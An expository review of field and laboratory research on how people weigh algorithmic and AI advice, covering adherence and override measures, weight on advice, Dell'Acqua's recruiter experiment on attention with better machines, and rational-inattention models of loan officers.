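# How people combine their own judgement with machine advice: evidence from field and laboratory experiments

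## What is measured when a person decides with machine advice?

Machine advice is a prediction, score or recommendation from an algorithm or AI system that a person may accept or reject. For example, a judge may read a risk score before a bail hearing, a radiologist may see a program's estimate that an X-ray shows pneumonia, or a shop manager may receive a proposed order quantity. Each situation involves a case, a recommendation, a person who makes the final decision, and an outcome that may or may not become known later. Organisations leave the final decision to a person partly to keep control and partly in the hope that the person will catch the machine's mistakes. Psychologists had long studied a similar situation in which a person makes an estimate, receives advice from another person and then answers again. Experiments with an AI system as the advisor multiplied from about 2020, according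 to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025).

An override is a final decision that departs from the machine's recommendation. Adherence is the share of cases in which the final decision matches it. Both terms describe behaviour, regardless of who was right. Over-reliance means following wrong machine advice when one's own judgement could have done better, and under-reliance means rejecting or discounting advice that is right. One reason overrides might improve decisions is that the person may have private information, which is information with predictive value that the algorithm does not use, such as a patient's remark during the examination.

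The hoped-for result is complementarity, in which a person and a machine together outperform either one alone. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) ask only whether the advised person does better than the machine alone, which is an easier test when the unaided person outperforms the machine.

### One hundred yes-or-no cases

Suppose a machine answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 85 right, and a person follows it in 80 of them. Adherence is 80%, but the quality of the joint decisions depends on which 20 answers the person overrides, because each override turns a wrong answer into a right one or a right answer into a wrong one. The joint decisions could be right in as many as 95 cases, if the overrides correct all 15 machine errors and change only 5 right answers, or in as few as 65, if all 20 overrides change right answers.

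| Which 20 cases the person overrides | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 machine errors and 5 others | 15 | 5 | 95% |
| Half errors, half right answers | 10 | 10 | 85% |
| A random 20 (on average) | 3 | 17 | 71% |
| Only cases the machine had right | 0 | 20 | 65% |

Schoeffer and colleagues prove the general version of this range for any level of adherence and any machine that is right more than half the time. Their analysis implies that joint accuracy equals the machine's accuracy, plus the share of cases in which an override corrects an error, minus the share in which an override replaces a right answer with a wrong one. So overriding helps only if more than half of the overrides correct an error.

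That standard is hard to meet when the machine is accurate. A person who overrides a machine with 85% accuracy at random will be right 15% of the time, so to do better than the machine, the person has to pick out cases in which it is more than three times as likely to err as usual. With 95% accuracy, the factor is ten. The standard also limits how often a person can override the machine and still improve on its accuracy. The example contains only 15 errors, so a person who overrides 30 cases can at best match the machine, and one who overrides more than 30 must do worse.

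The half-way mark applies to yes-or-no answers where both kinds of mistake are equally harmful. With three possible diagnoses, a person can replace one wrong diagnosis with another, which leaves accuracy unchanged. And if missing a fracture is five times as harmful as a false alarm, changing the machine's "fracture" to "no fracture" reduces expected harm only if the change is right more than five times in six, while the opposite change does so if it is right more than one time in six.

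### Telling reliance from agreement

High adherence to a machine's advice may occur without the advice having any influence. If a person working alone would have given the machine's answer in 78 of 100 cases, adherence of 80% reflects hardly any influence. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines reliance as the probability that the final decision matches the machine's answer when the person's own answer differs from it.

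*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes four possible outcomes when a person's first answer differs from the machine's advice and one of the two is right. The person starts out right or wrong, then either keeps that answer or switches to the machine's. Researchers use counts of these outcomes to calculate two ratios. "Relative self-reliance" is the share of people who keep their answer among those who were right and received wrong advice. "Relative AI reliance" is the share who switch among those who were wrong and received right advice.

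Guo and colleagues go further by measuring how much each kind of mistake lowers a participant's score. They imagine an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both answers, knows how likely each answer is to be right, and picks the likelier one. This decision-maker's score is the ceiling, and the score of whichever source is better alone is the floor. A real participant can fall short of the ceiling by siding with the machine too often or too seldom overall ("reliance loss"), or by siding with it in the wrong cases ("discrimination loss"). To separate the two losses, the researchers compute what the ideal decision-maker would have scored if forced to accept the machine's answer exactly as often as the participant did.

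Guo and colleagues then reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues that used questions from the American law school admission test. Participants followed the machine more often than was ideal, but correcting the overall rate would have gained them very little, because nearly all the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In an older experiment by Lai and Tan on fake hotel reviews, the machine was so much more accurate than the people that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from the human answers. The design therefore left little room for people and machine together to outperform the machine alone. These calculations give an optimistic estimate of the best achievable performance, since no two texts are alike and the ideal decision-maker in effect learns from hindsight, but a coarser calculation led to the same conclusions.

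Their method also explains how two seemingly conflicting accounts of the same data can both be true. When a person with advice does worse than the machine alone, it is natural to conclude that the person followed the advice too little. Researchers who examine the data case by case often report that the main fault was accepting wrong advice. Someone who cannot tell good advice from bad can make both errors. The random overrider in the table, for example, rejects 17 right recommendations and accepts 12 wrong ones.

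Researchers have not settled on one way of scoring how people use advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on "appropriate reliance", the usual name for following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Ten of the experiments compare only the final decision with the advice, ten use the two ratios that start from the person's first answer, and two classify the machine's influence as helpful or harmful. If someone starts with a wrong answer, receives the same wrong answer from the machine and keeps it, a comparison of final decisions counts this as over-reliance, the two ratios exclude it, and the influence scheme counts it as "detrimental reliance". The review also found that 13 experiments measured over-reliance and only 8 measured under-reliance, so the literature is better equipped to detect too much reliance than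 too little.

More recent work tends to report the components of reliance. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) separates correct from detrimental adherence and corrective from detrimental overrides. In its yes-or-no task with fixed advice, "appropriate reliance" is the same as joint accuracy, and only the components show how people reached that accuracy.

### Weight on advice

Where the answer is a number, a person can also go part of the way. Weight on advice records how far:

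weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

*Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* gives the example of estimating a flight distance. Someone guesses 400 km, receives the advice 500 km and settles on 450 km. They have moved 50 of the 100 km towards the advice, so their weight on the advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it.

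Experiments typically find an average weight of advice near 0.3, according to *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, which means that people favour their own first guess. The weight varies with the advisor's reputation. In *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, which covers 129 datasets and 17,296 participants, it was 0.32 for advisors whose description suggested low quality, 0.37 for neutral descriptions and 0.48 for high quality. Recent figures for AI advice are somewhat higher. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a mean of 0.51 in computational pathology, where software analyses images of tissue. In the forecasting experiment of *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), the weights were 0.65 for a company's AI system and 0.55 for both a personal AI and a human expert. The margins of error are wide (0.42 to 0.79 for the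 company's system), so the experiment does not prove that people favour machines over experts.

The measure is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because the formula divides by zero, so researchers drop these trials. In *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* the advice was always the correct answer, so the 16 trials dropped for this reason were those in which the participant's first estimate was already correct. When the final estimate overshoots the advice, some researchers delete the trial and others set the value to 1. Small gaps between the advice and the first estimate can produce extreme ratios. In the forecasting data, excluding gaps below five units and limiting ratios to the range from 0 to 1 lowers the weight on the personal AI from 0.55 to 0.41. An average can also mislead, because 0.5 may describe a group in which everyone splits the difference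 or one in which half ignore the advice and half adopt it fully.

The best weight to give a machine's estimate depends on the errors that the person and the machine make. If their errors are unbiased and unrelated, and the machine's average squared error is a third of the person's, the most accurate blend gives the machine a weight of 0.75. If the two are equally accurate, the best weight is 0.5. The pathology participants moved towards the software's estimate whether this made their own estimate better or worse.

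### Own answer first, or advice first

Weight on advice and the two reliance ratios all require the person to give an answer before seeing the advice. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed collected this first answer. Experimenters can instead show the case and the advice together, as in much real work, but then they cannot observe what the person would have decided alone.

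Asking people for their own judgement before showing them the advice also changes how they use it. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) gave 19 veterinary radiologists 40 X-rays of dogs and an AI tool that estimated the likelihood of 33 possible findings in each. Some radiologists saw the AI's estimates from the start, while others had to record a provisional reading first. Those who recorded a reading first agreed with the AI less, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely revised their reading when it differed from the AI's estimates. Some of the apparent distrust of machines in studies with this design may therefore be reluctance to change an answer already given.

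It is less clear how accuracy is affected by whether advice comes before or after a person's own judgement. In *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, physicians diagnosed best, and were better at telling right advice from wrong, when the advice came after their own first diagnosis. In *From Tool to Teammate*, overall scores did not differ significantly between clinicians who consulted an AI first (85%) and those who consulted it second (82%), but those who consulted it first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. Adherence rates from experiments with different orders are therefore not directly comparable.

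### Four kinds of study

The most common setting is an online task in which crowd workers, for a small fee, judge hotel reviews or defendants' profiles with a model's help. The researcher knows the correct answers, controls when the machine errs and randomly assigns people to different versions of the task. This makes online tasks good for isolating a cause, but they are a weak guide to what experts do. Of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 used novices and 7 simulated the AI instead of running one.

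Other experiments keep the random assignment and the answer key but recruit professionals, such as the radiologists in *Who Goes First?*, by Fogliato and colleagues, or the recruiters in Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's experiment on machine quality and effort. These experiments capture professional skill and habit, but the decisions still have no real consequences. The mix of cases is also often artificial. *Who Goes First?*, for example, deliberately favoured X-rays on which experts had disagreed. Some studies labelled "randomised trials" also belong in this group. *From Tool to Teammate* is one, because the clinicians' scores came from a quiz.

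A randomised trial in live work assigns actual patients, employees or branches to conditions with or without the machine and compares the results. Because people decide under real time pressure, fatigue and consequences, the trial can show a hospital or an employer whether introducing the system changed results. It is harder to learn why, because staff seldom record an opinion before they see the advice. Colleagues without the machine may also learn from those who have it, and rare harms show up only in very large samples.

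Observational studies use an organisation's existing records of recommendations, overrides and results, which can cover years of decisions with real stakes. But people choose which cases to override, which makes the results hard to interpret. If the loans on which officers overrode a credit score default more often than the rest, the officers may have judged badly, or they may have overridden the score mainly in hard cases. Researchers can partly overcome this problem when cases reach officials more or less at random, because strict and lenient officials then handle comparable people.

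### When the right answer is missing

Court records also contain outcomes only for cases decided one way, a problem statisticians call selective labels. Suppose a judge releases 600 of 1,000 defendants, and 90 of those released fail to return to court. Nobody observes what the other 400 would have done. A researcher who asks whether a risk score would have chosen better can count the failures among released defendants whom the score would have detained, but not among detained defendants whom the score would have released. The researcher could estimate the missing failures from the failure rate of released defendants with the same score, but that assumes the judge saw nothing else relevant in the courtroom, and whether judges have such private information is the point in dispute.

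When a judge releases someone against the score's advice, that person's later conduct will show whether the override was a mistake. There is no such check when a judge detains someone against the score's advice, because nobody can observe what that person would have done if released. Refused loans, rejected job applicants and child-protection calls that nobody investigated raise similar difficulties.

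In medicine a true answer often exists, but nobody can observe it directly. Fogliato and colleagues counted a finding as present when at least half of a panel of 10 to 13 radiologists had marked it. Agreement within the panel was weak, with a kappa of 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The study counted an override as correct if it moved towards the majority, so a participant who spotted something the majority had missed would be scored as wrong. Only 91 of the 1,320 possible findings were present, so answering "absent" every time would have scored 93%.

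### Pay and instructions

Checking a machine's advice takes effort, and a participant on a flat fee earns nothing extra for doing it. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) examined 97 papers that used crowd workers to study decisions made with AI advice. Fifty-two mention a bonus, most often for performance. Eight do not mention payment, and only 12 discuss how the payment might have affected the results.

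Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, also argue that an experimenter who alleges bias must have given participants enough information to find the best choice. Someone who takes an umbrella because the forecast gives a high chance of rain has not made a mistake if the day stays dry. Likewise, following advice that turns out wrong is a mistake only if the person had grounds to know better. In one of their examples, participants use a model that predicts delays to decide whether to book flights. They learn that the model is 80% accurate and see its "confidence", but they don't learn how common delays are or exactly what the confidence figure refers to, so even a perfect reasoner could not work out the chance of a delay.

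Hullman and colleagues checked 39 experiments from 2018 to 2021 in which researchers had drawn conclusions about flaws in human decisions. Only 10 gave participants enough information in at least one condition. Fourteen paid a flat rate, and only 7 scored answers by the same rule they used for payment. When the scoring and payment rules differ, sensible decisions can be counted as errors. If one kind of mistake reduces pay more than another, a sensible participant will try to avoid it even if that means making more mistakes of the other kind, and a researcher who measures only accuracy will treat this as poor judgement.

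Evidence on how stakes affect reliance is mixed. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) presents a model in which over-reliance results from a task's rewards, and supports it with an experiment. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), financial incentives made people with AI advice more accurate because they became more willing to override it, but made no meaningful difference for people without advice. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), by contrast, participants facing higher stakes tended to defer more to the AI when it was wrong.

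## Does better machine advice make people pay less attention?

Checking a machine's recommendation helps only when the machine has made a mistake. As machines improve, each check is less likely to find one, so a sensible worker may check less and miss errors that a more careful worker would have caught. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), named this loss of attention after drivers who stop watching the road because the car usually steers itself well. He also claims that the loss can be so large that people perform better with a worse machine.

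### A model of effort

In Dell’Acqua's model a recruiter must hire or reject a candidate who is either good or bad. The recruiter first sees a score s between 0 and 1 from a machine. Good candidates tend to get high scores and bad candidates low ones, with these probability densities:

good candidate: a·s^(a−1)

bad candidate: a·(1−s)^(a−1)

The parameter a is the machine's precision. When a = 1, both densities are flat, so the score carries no information. As a grows, the scores of good candidates concentrate near 1 and those of bad candidates near 0, until the score alone is enough to tell them apart.

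The recruiter uses the score and the share of good candidates in the pool to work out the probability that this candidate is good, known as the posterior. The recruiter can decide using the posterior alone or study the application, which always reveals whether the candidate is good but takes effort C. C lies between 0 and 1/2 on a scale where a right decision is worth 1. Studying the application is worthwhile only if the risk of being wrong without it exceeds C. The recruiter therefore studies it when the posterior lies between C and 1 − C, and otherwise follows the machine's advice.

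Suppose half of the candidates are good. A machine deciding alone would hire everyone with a score above 1/2 and would err with probability (1/2)^a, so 75% accuracy corresponds to a = 2 and 85% accuracy to a ≈ 2.74. The recruiter and the machine together err only when a misleading score is so extreme that the recruiter does not check it. That happens with probability t^a, where

t = r/(1+r) and r = (C/(1−C))^(1/(a−1))

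Here the recruiter rejects candidates who score below t and hires those who score above 1 − t, in both cases without looking further. If C = 0.1 and the machine is 75% accurate, then r = 1/9 and t = 0.1, so the recruiter and machine together err in 0.1² = 1.0% of cases. If the machine is 85% accurate, t rises to 0.22 and they err in 1.6% of cases.

| Machine's accuracy alone | Cases the recruiter checks | Errors of the pair | Errors of the pair if a check is right only 90% of the time |
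|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (useless) | 100% | 0% | 10.0% |
| 75% | 80% | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| 85% | 49% | 1.6% | 7.3% |
| 95% | 16% | 0.9% | 2.8% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The third column illustrates Dell'Acqua's main theorem, that the pair's accuracy falls and then rises as the machine becomes more precise. The recruiter checks everything when the machine is useless and has no need to check when it is perfect. Between these extremes, the recruiter always misses some mistakes. For C = 0.1, the pair does worst with a machine that is about 85% accurate.

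The recruiter in this example has good reason to put in less effort. Moving from the 75% machine to the 85% machine leads to more mistakes, but the saved effort more than makes up for them, and the recruiter's payoff, after subtracting effort, rises from 0.910 to 0.935. Acemoglu et al. (2026) argue similarly that people may put in less effort when they use generative AI, mainly because they no longer need that effort to decide well. An employer who wants right decisions is worse off, because the saved effort benefits only the recruiter.

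A second theorem concerns people who underestimate the machine's accuracy. Suppose the recruiter has the 85% machine but believes it is only 75% accurate. The recruiter will apply the stricter cut-off of 0.1, check 75% of the candidates instead of 49%, and err in only 0.2% of cases. In this model, such distrust never makes decisions less accurate, because every extra check reveals the truth.

Both theorems depend heavily on that assumption. An unaided recruiter in the model is never wrong, so a machine can save effort but cannot improve a decision. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that if effort raised accuracy without guaranteeing it, the U would become a J, with precise machines giving better results than useless ones. He also notes that the model excludes overconfident people who overrule a more accurate machine.

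The last column of the table assumes that people who check get the right answer only 90% of the time, however accurate the machine is. In that case, improving the machine's accuracy from 75% to 85% reduces the pair's errors from 10.0% to 7.3%. There is still a range where a more accurate machine increases the pair's errors, but the increase is small and occurs at lower levels of machine accuracy, with errors peaking at about 10.5% when the machine is 70% accurate. Whether a less accurate machine leads to fewer errors therefore depends on how accurate people are when they check.

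### The experiment with recruiters

Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 recruiters hired through an online freelance platform. He paid them their usual hourly rates, which averaged $40.25, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each recruiter had an hour to review 44 applications for a software engineering job and decide whom to interview, based only on mathematical ability. The applications came from an OECD survey of adult skills whose respondents had taken a mathematics test, so he knew the right answer for each. Recruiters had to click to open the sections of an application, so he could measure their clicks as well as the time they spent.

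He assigned the recruiters at random to four groups of about 45. One group had no AI, and the other three each had a different one, which was right in about 75%, about 85% or all of the cases. The two imperfect algorithms came from an earlier experiment in which about 400 software engineers had tried to predict the test scores. The 85% AI was the best of the engineers' algorithms, and the 75% AI combined two middling ones.

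Recruiters read in the instructions how accurate their AI was. They then practised on 4 applications without it and 8 with it, and learned after each decision whether they had been right. The main analysis covers 5,184 evaluations of the remaining 32 applications, which came without feedback, and excludes 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. The accuracy, time and click figures below for the AI groups are the average without AI plus the estimated effect of each AI.

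| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adherence | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Right decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Confidence-weighted accuracy (1 to 10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Clicks per application | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |

Recruiters with the 75% AI were right one percentage point more often than those with the 85% AI. If the choice of AI had no effect, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about half the time (p = 0.52). The difference is of borderline statistical significance only on the confidence-weighted measure, where p = 0.06, or 0.05 after adjusting for the recruiters' experience and their accuracy before they had the AI.

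For the confidence-weighted measure, recruiters rated how sure they were of each decision. A right decision scored from 6 to 10 points as confidence rose, and a wrong one from 5 down to 1. Turning a wrong decision into a right one can add at most nine points, so one more right decision in a hundred raises the average by at most 0.09 points, less than half of the 0.21-point gap between the groups. The rest must come from how sure recruiters were of their right and wrong decisions. That may matter to an employer who uses the confidence ratings, but it would not change who gets an interview.

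The difference in time is much clearer. Recruiters with the 75% AI spent ten seconds longer on each application than recruiters without AI, an increase of half. Recruiters with the 85% AI spent 1.4 seconds less than those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So there is no clear evidence that the better AI made recruiters less attentive than they were when working alone. The two AI groups differed because the weaker AI slowed people down. Dell'Acqua's model does not predict this slowdown, since no machine in it can raise effort above the unaided level, although a model of scarce attention can predict it. The number of clicks did not differ significantly. Recruiters with the weaker AI apparently took longer over much the same information, and they may have spent some of that time deciding whether to believe the recommendation.

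Experience seemed to matter. Among the 72% of recruiters who said they had considerable experience in hiring, the 75% AI raised the share of right decisions by 3.1 points over no AI, and the 85% AI raised it by 1.0. Among the less experienced, the 85% AI helped more (2.5 points against 0.4). The experienced recruiters also gained less from the perfect AI (10.9 points against 16.8). Dell'Acqua concludes that experienced recruiters think for themselves, which helps when the machine is weak and hurts when it is perfect. The pattern is plausible, but the margins of error are wide compared with most of these gaps. The paper's claim that recruiters learned to work better with the weaker AI has less support, because the advantage of recruiters using it over those without AI was 3.3 points in the first half of the 32 applications and 3.1 in the second.

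The 53% adherence figure for the 75% AI is also hard to reconcile with the accuracy figures. To get about 75 of every 100 decisions right at that rate, recruiters would have had to correct roughly 24 of the AI's 25 errors while wrongly overriding 23 of its right answers. People who were right 72% of the time on their own are unlikely to have caught nearly every error. Even if they had ignored the AI, they would have agreed with it in about 61% of cases, assuming that its errors were unrelated to theirs. One of these figures probably doesn't measure what it seems to. For the perfect AI, adherence and accuracy are both 85%, and they should be equal because its advice is always right.

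### What the result supports

Jason Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, pointed out that the comparison between the two groups leaves out the obvious alternative of using the AI without recruiters. The 85% AI would have scored 85% by itself, but the recruiters brought it down to about 74%. With the 75% AI, their good and bad overrides roughly cancelled out. Even recruiters who had the perfect AI, and were told it was more than 99% accurate, rejected 15% of its recommendations. On these numbers, the main problem was that people intervened too much rather than paying too little attention. Fuqua (2026), in the newsletter *Human Review as the AI Bottleneck*, describes a similar pattern in a Yale trial with more than 500 professionals. Stronger models produced better work before human review, but reviewers often edited it back towards the average.

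The experiment was also a poor match for the model. The model's recruiter finds the truth by making an effort, whereas the real recruiters, working alone, were less accurate than even the weaker AI. When people's own judgement is that limited, keeping them attentive cannot help much. A machine's quality could matter more in jobs where people have information the machine lacks, the setting Dell'Acqua had in mind, but these recruiters had only short profiles drawn from the same survey data that the algorithms used.

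Collins's other main objection is that the instructions given to the groups differed in more than the percentage. Recruiters were told that the 85% AI had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", while the 75% AI had performed "well" and made "some mistakes". They were also told that the employer was "very pleased" with the candidates the 85% AI selected, but only "pleased" with those the 75% AI selected. Any of these words could have affected how closely recruiters looked. Practice would have done little to correct a wrong impression, since over eight applications the 75% AI makes two errors on average and the 85% AI makes 1.2.

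Collins suspects that the adjectives mattered more than the numbers and proposes testing this by giving the stronger AI the weaker one's description. If that made recruiters more attentive, an employer could keep the stronger AI and describe it more modestly.

He also doubted that the difference in accuracy would replicate, though he was more confident about time and effort. No replication or journal version appears to have followed. *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, an article from Dell'Acqua's own HBS AI Institute, still cites the 2022 working paper, yet calls the results "clear and striking". Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, which Collins quotes, reports that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than recruiters with no AI. In the data, the recruiters with high-quality AI did slightly better, though the difference could be due to chance.

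The experiment therefore gives good evidence that people spend longer on a case when they believe their machine is weaker, but only weak evidence that they make better decisions with a weaker machine than with a stronger one as a result.

### Effort when the machine is sure

A much larger experiment tested the mechanism more directly. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) asked online participants to judge whether statements from Wikipedia were true or false. Participants could look things up, and they earned 35 cents for each right answer, plus a chance of winning $20 that rose with their accuracy. Next to each statement they saw an AI's estimate of the probability that it was true. The estimates came from GPT-4o, a leading AI system when the experiment ran in 2024, and the researchers had adjusted them so that, for example, about 70% of the statements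 rated 70% were true. Participants therefore knew the AI's confidence in each case, as the recruiter in the model does, and did not have to rely on a general accuracy figure.

In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI put the chance that it was true at 100% than when it put the chance at 50%. Part of this difference could arise because statements that are easy for the AI are also easy for people. In the second stage, however, the same people judged some statements with the AI's estimate and others without it. Showing the estimate reduced the average time from 48 to 45 seconds and the share of statements for which people used outside sources from 69% to 63%. It saved about seven seconds when the AI put the probability of truth above 75%, four when it put it below 25%, and one second in between, which is indistinguishable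 from zero. People seem to put in less effort when the AI is more confident, as the model predicts.

This loss of effort had little effect on accuracy overall. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that the accuracy of participants' own judgement, leaving aside the AI's estimate, fell by 2.7 percentage points on statements that the AI rated as probably false, but by only about 0.1 points across all statements. Seeing the AI's estimate raised the accuracy of final answers from 68.9% to 72.3%.

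To test whether a better AI could make people less accurate, the researchers plotted people's accuracy against the AI's estimate. A better AI gives fewer vague estimates and more that are close to 0% or 100%. From the first-stage data, the researchers predicted that people would be right about 64% of the time when the AI's estimate was 57%, 73% of the time when it was 24%, and 79% of the time when it was 81%. If a better AI could divide the statements it had rated 57% into some rated 24% and others rated 81%, people's accuracy on those statements would rise from 64% to about 76%. More precise advice helps wherever the curve is convex, meaning that accuracy at a middling estimate is no higher than the average accuracy at the sharper estimates that could replace it. A better AI could reduce accuracy only if the curve were concave somewhere, and the researchers found no sign that it was (p =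 0.96 in a test that would have detected a clear departure from convexity).

An August 2026 revision used the same curve to predict how accurate people would be with a much better AI. GPT-5.6 Sol, working alone with web access, correctly classified 86% of a sample of the statements. The calculation predicts that people who saw its estimates would be right 83% of the time, compared with 74% with GPT-4o. They would be less accurate than the AI alone because they tend to stick to their own view when the AI is confident and usually right.

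The calculation assumes that people respond to a 90% estimate in the same way whichever system it comes from. But someone who has worked for months with a nearly faultless system might stop reading the cases altogether, and an experiment that took the typical participant about 45 minutes cannot rule that out. The experiment is still evidence against a general rule that better advice leads to worse decisions.

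### The price of vigilance

Attention may still become a problem for employers as errors become rare. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes a theory by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon in which the pay needed to keep people checking rises sharply as the AI becomes more reliable. Suppose each check costs a reviewer a dollar's worth of effort, and the employer pays only for errors the reviewer catches. If the machine errs in a quarter of cases, a reward of $4 per error makes checking worthwhile. If it errs in one case in a hundred, the reward has to be $100. The employer may accept this if a missed error is very costly, but otherwise may prefer to let the machine decide alone.

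People also respond to how much effort it takes to correct a mistake they have noticed. In the *Bias in the Loop* experiment, some participants who flagged an error in an AI's suggestion also had to type in the right value. They made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions than participants who only had to flag the error. In Dell'Acqua's model, the extra typing raises C, which is easier to change than the quality of the machine.

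*Bias in the Loop* also offers some support for the theorem about distrust. Participants who were sceptical of AI detected errors more reliably and were more accurate overall, while those who favoured automation accepted more wrong suggestions. But the study did not assign these attitudes at random, so sceptics may have differed in other ways, such as how carefully they usually work.

### Recruiters who received wrong advice

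People who say they distrust a machine can still be misled by its mistakes. Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux (2022), in *Should I Trust the Artificial Intelligence to Recruit?*, asked 694 French professionals who take part in hiring to compare two invented CVs for a human resources manager job. One CV fitted the job description and the other was clearly less suitable. Some participants received no advice. Others read a recommendation for either the suitable or the less suitable candidate, which came from either the head of a recruitment agency or an algorithm by a fictional start-up.

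Without advice, 35.8% of participants ranked the unsuitable CV first. After a wrong recommendation from the algorithm, 55.4% did so, compared with 40% after a wrong recommendation from the human expert. The algorithm's correct recommendations barely changed the scores participants gave the two CVs. Yet participants rated the human expert's advice as more trustworthy than the algorithm's, even when both were wrong, so an employer relying on those ratings would have expected the human expert's mistakes to mislead them more.

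In the French experiment, more experienced recruiters were somewhat more likely to follow the algorithm's wrong recommendation, although the evidence is borderline. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, experienced recruiters seemed more independent of the AI than less experienced ones. Given these conflicting results, it would be unwise to assume that experience protects against bad advice. The results might differ because Dell'Acqua's freelancers had practised with their AI and knew its accuracy, while the French participants saw a single recommendation from an unfamiliar system.

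Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux did not vary the quality of the algorithm, so their experiment cannot show whether a better one would have made recruiters less careful. But it suggests that people can follow wrong advice even when they are paying attention. Participants had to pass attention questions and identify the differences between the two CVs before they ranked them. Many of those who then chose the unsuitable candidate may have concluded, as the researchers suggest, that the algorithm had detected something they had missed.

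## Can machine input add effort and errors when attention is scarce?

The recruiter in Dell'Acqua's model reads every application when working alone, so a machine can only save effort. Many people don't have time to be so thorough. A loan officer with many weak applications may reject most of them at a glance, but has a reason to open a file if a machine finds something promising in it. *Human and Machine* (Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt, 2024) models this situation. In the model, free and correct information from a machine never makes decisions less accurate overall, but it can lead people to work harder and make one kind of mistake more often.

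### The price of attention

The model belongs to a family called rational inattention, which the economist Christopher Sims introduced in the early 2000s. A person can investigate a case in any way and as closely as they like, but pays in proportion to the uncertainty that the investigation removes. The measure of uncertainty is entropy. If μ is the probability that a case is good, entropy is

H(μ) = −μ ln μ − (1−μ) ln(1−μ)

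Entropy is zero when the person is sure and reaches its maximum of 0.69 at even odds. An investigation costs λ times the average fall in entropy. The attention cost λ is higher for someone short of time or doing several things at once. A right decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. Behaviour depends only on the ratio of λ to the stakes, so doubling the reward for a right decision has the same effect as halving λ.

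The best plan is to look until one of two fixed levels of confidence is reached. The person accepts when the probability that the case is good has risen to e^(1/λ)/(e^(1/λ)+1), and rejects when it has fallen to 1/(e^(1/λ)+1). With λ = 1 these levels are 73% and 27%. If the probability lies outside this range from the start, the person decides without looking, because they are already surer than any investigation worth its price would leave them. Inside the range, the probability of accepting is

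p = μ/(1−e^(−1/λ)) − (1−μ)/(e^(1/λ)−1)

which rises in a straight line from 0 at the lower limit to 1 at the upper one. As attention becomes more expensive, the range shrinks towards 50%.

A case is good only if both of its components are good, and the machine accurately reveals the first without any effort from the person. If that component is bad, so is the case, and there is nothing left to investigate. If it is good, the case is more likely to be good than it seemed before, and the person decides whether to investigate the second component.

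### A loan officer with little time

Suppose a loan application is good only if the applicant's accounts are sound and the business plan is viable, and 20% of applications meet both conditions. With λ = 1, an officer working alone rejects every application without reading it and is right 80% of the time.

Now a machine checks the accounts and finds them sound in 40% of applications. The officer rejects the other 60%, always correctly. Half of the remaining applications are good, so the officer starts reading them and decides correctly in 73% of cases. Overall accuracy rises to 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.73, or 89%. But the officer now accepts half of the applications they read, and 27% of those acceptances are mistakes. Bad applications accepted (false positives) therefore rise from none to 5.4% of all applications, while good applications rejected fall from 20% to 5.4%. The officer's effort rises from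 zero to 0.044 per application, on the scale where a correct decision is worth 1.

The table repeats the calculation for other attention costs. Each cell gives the figure for the officer alone, then with the machine.

| Attention cost λ | Accuracy | False positives | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 98.2% → 99.3% | 0.3% → 0.4% | 0.103 → 0.060 |
| 0.5 | 88.1% → 95.2% | 1.3% → 2.4% | 0.068 → 0.066 |
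| 1 | 80.0% → 89.2% | 0% → 5.4% | 0 → 0.044 |
| 2 | 80.0% → 84.9% | 0% → 7.6% | 0 → 0.024 |

An officer with plenty of time reads everything anyway, so the machine saves work by removing the hopeless cases. Once λ exceeds about 0.51, the machine adds work, because it makes the outcome uncertain for applications that the officer would otherwise have skimmed or skipped. Boyacı and colleagues' finding that machines add effort for the people under most pressure compares the same person with and without a machine. A hurried officer with the machine still does less than a relaxed one. The effect also has a limit, which doesn't show up in this example because the odds are even. If sound accounts raised the probability only to 40%, an officer with λ above about 2.5 would again read nothing.

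More false positives may be acceptable, depending on who bears the consequences. The officer in the example treats both kinds of mistake alike, but a bank that loses more than 2.7 times as much by making a bad loan as by refusing a good one would be worse off with the machine, even though the officer is right more often. When half or fewer of the cases are good, the machine can never reduce the share that people accept, so an organisation that mainly fears wrong acceptances has reason to monitor that share after installing a machine.

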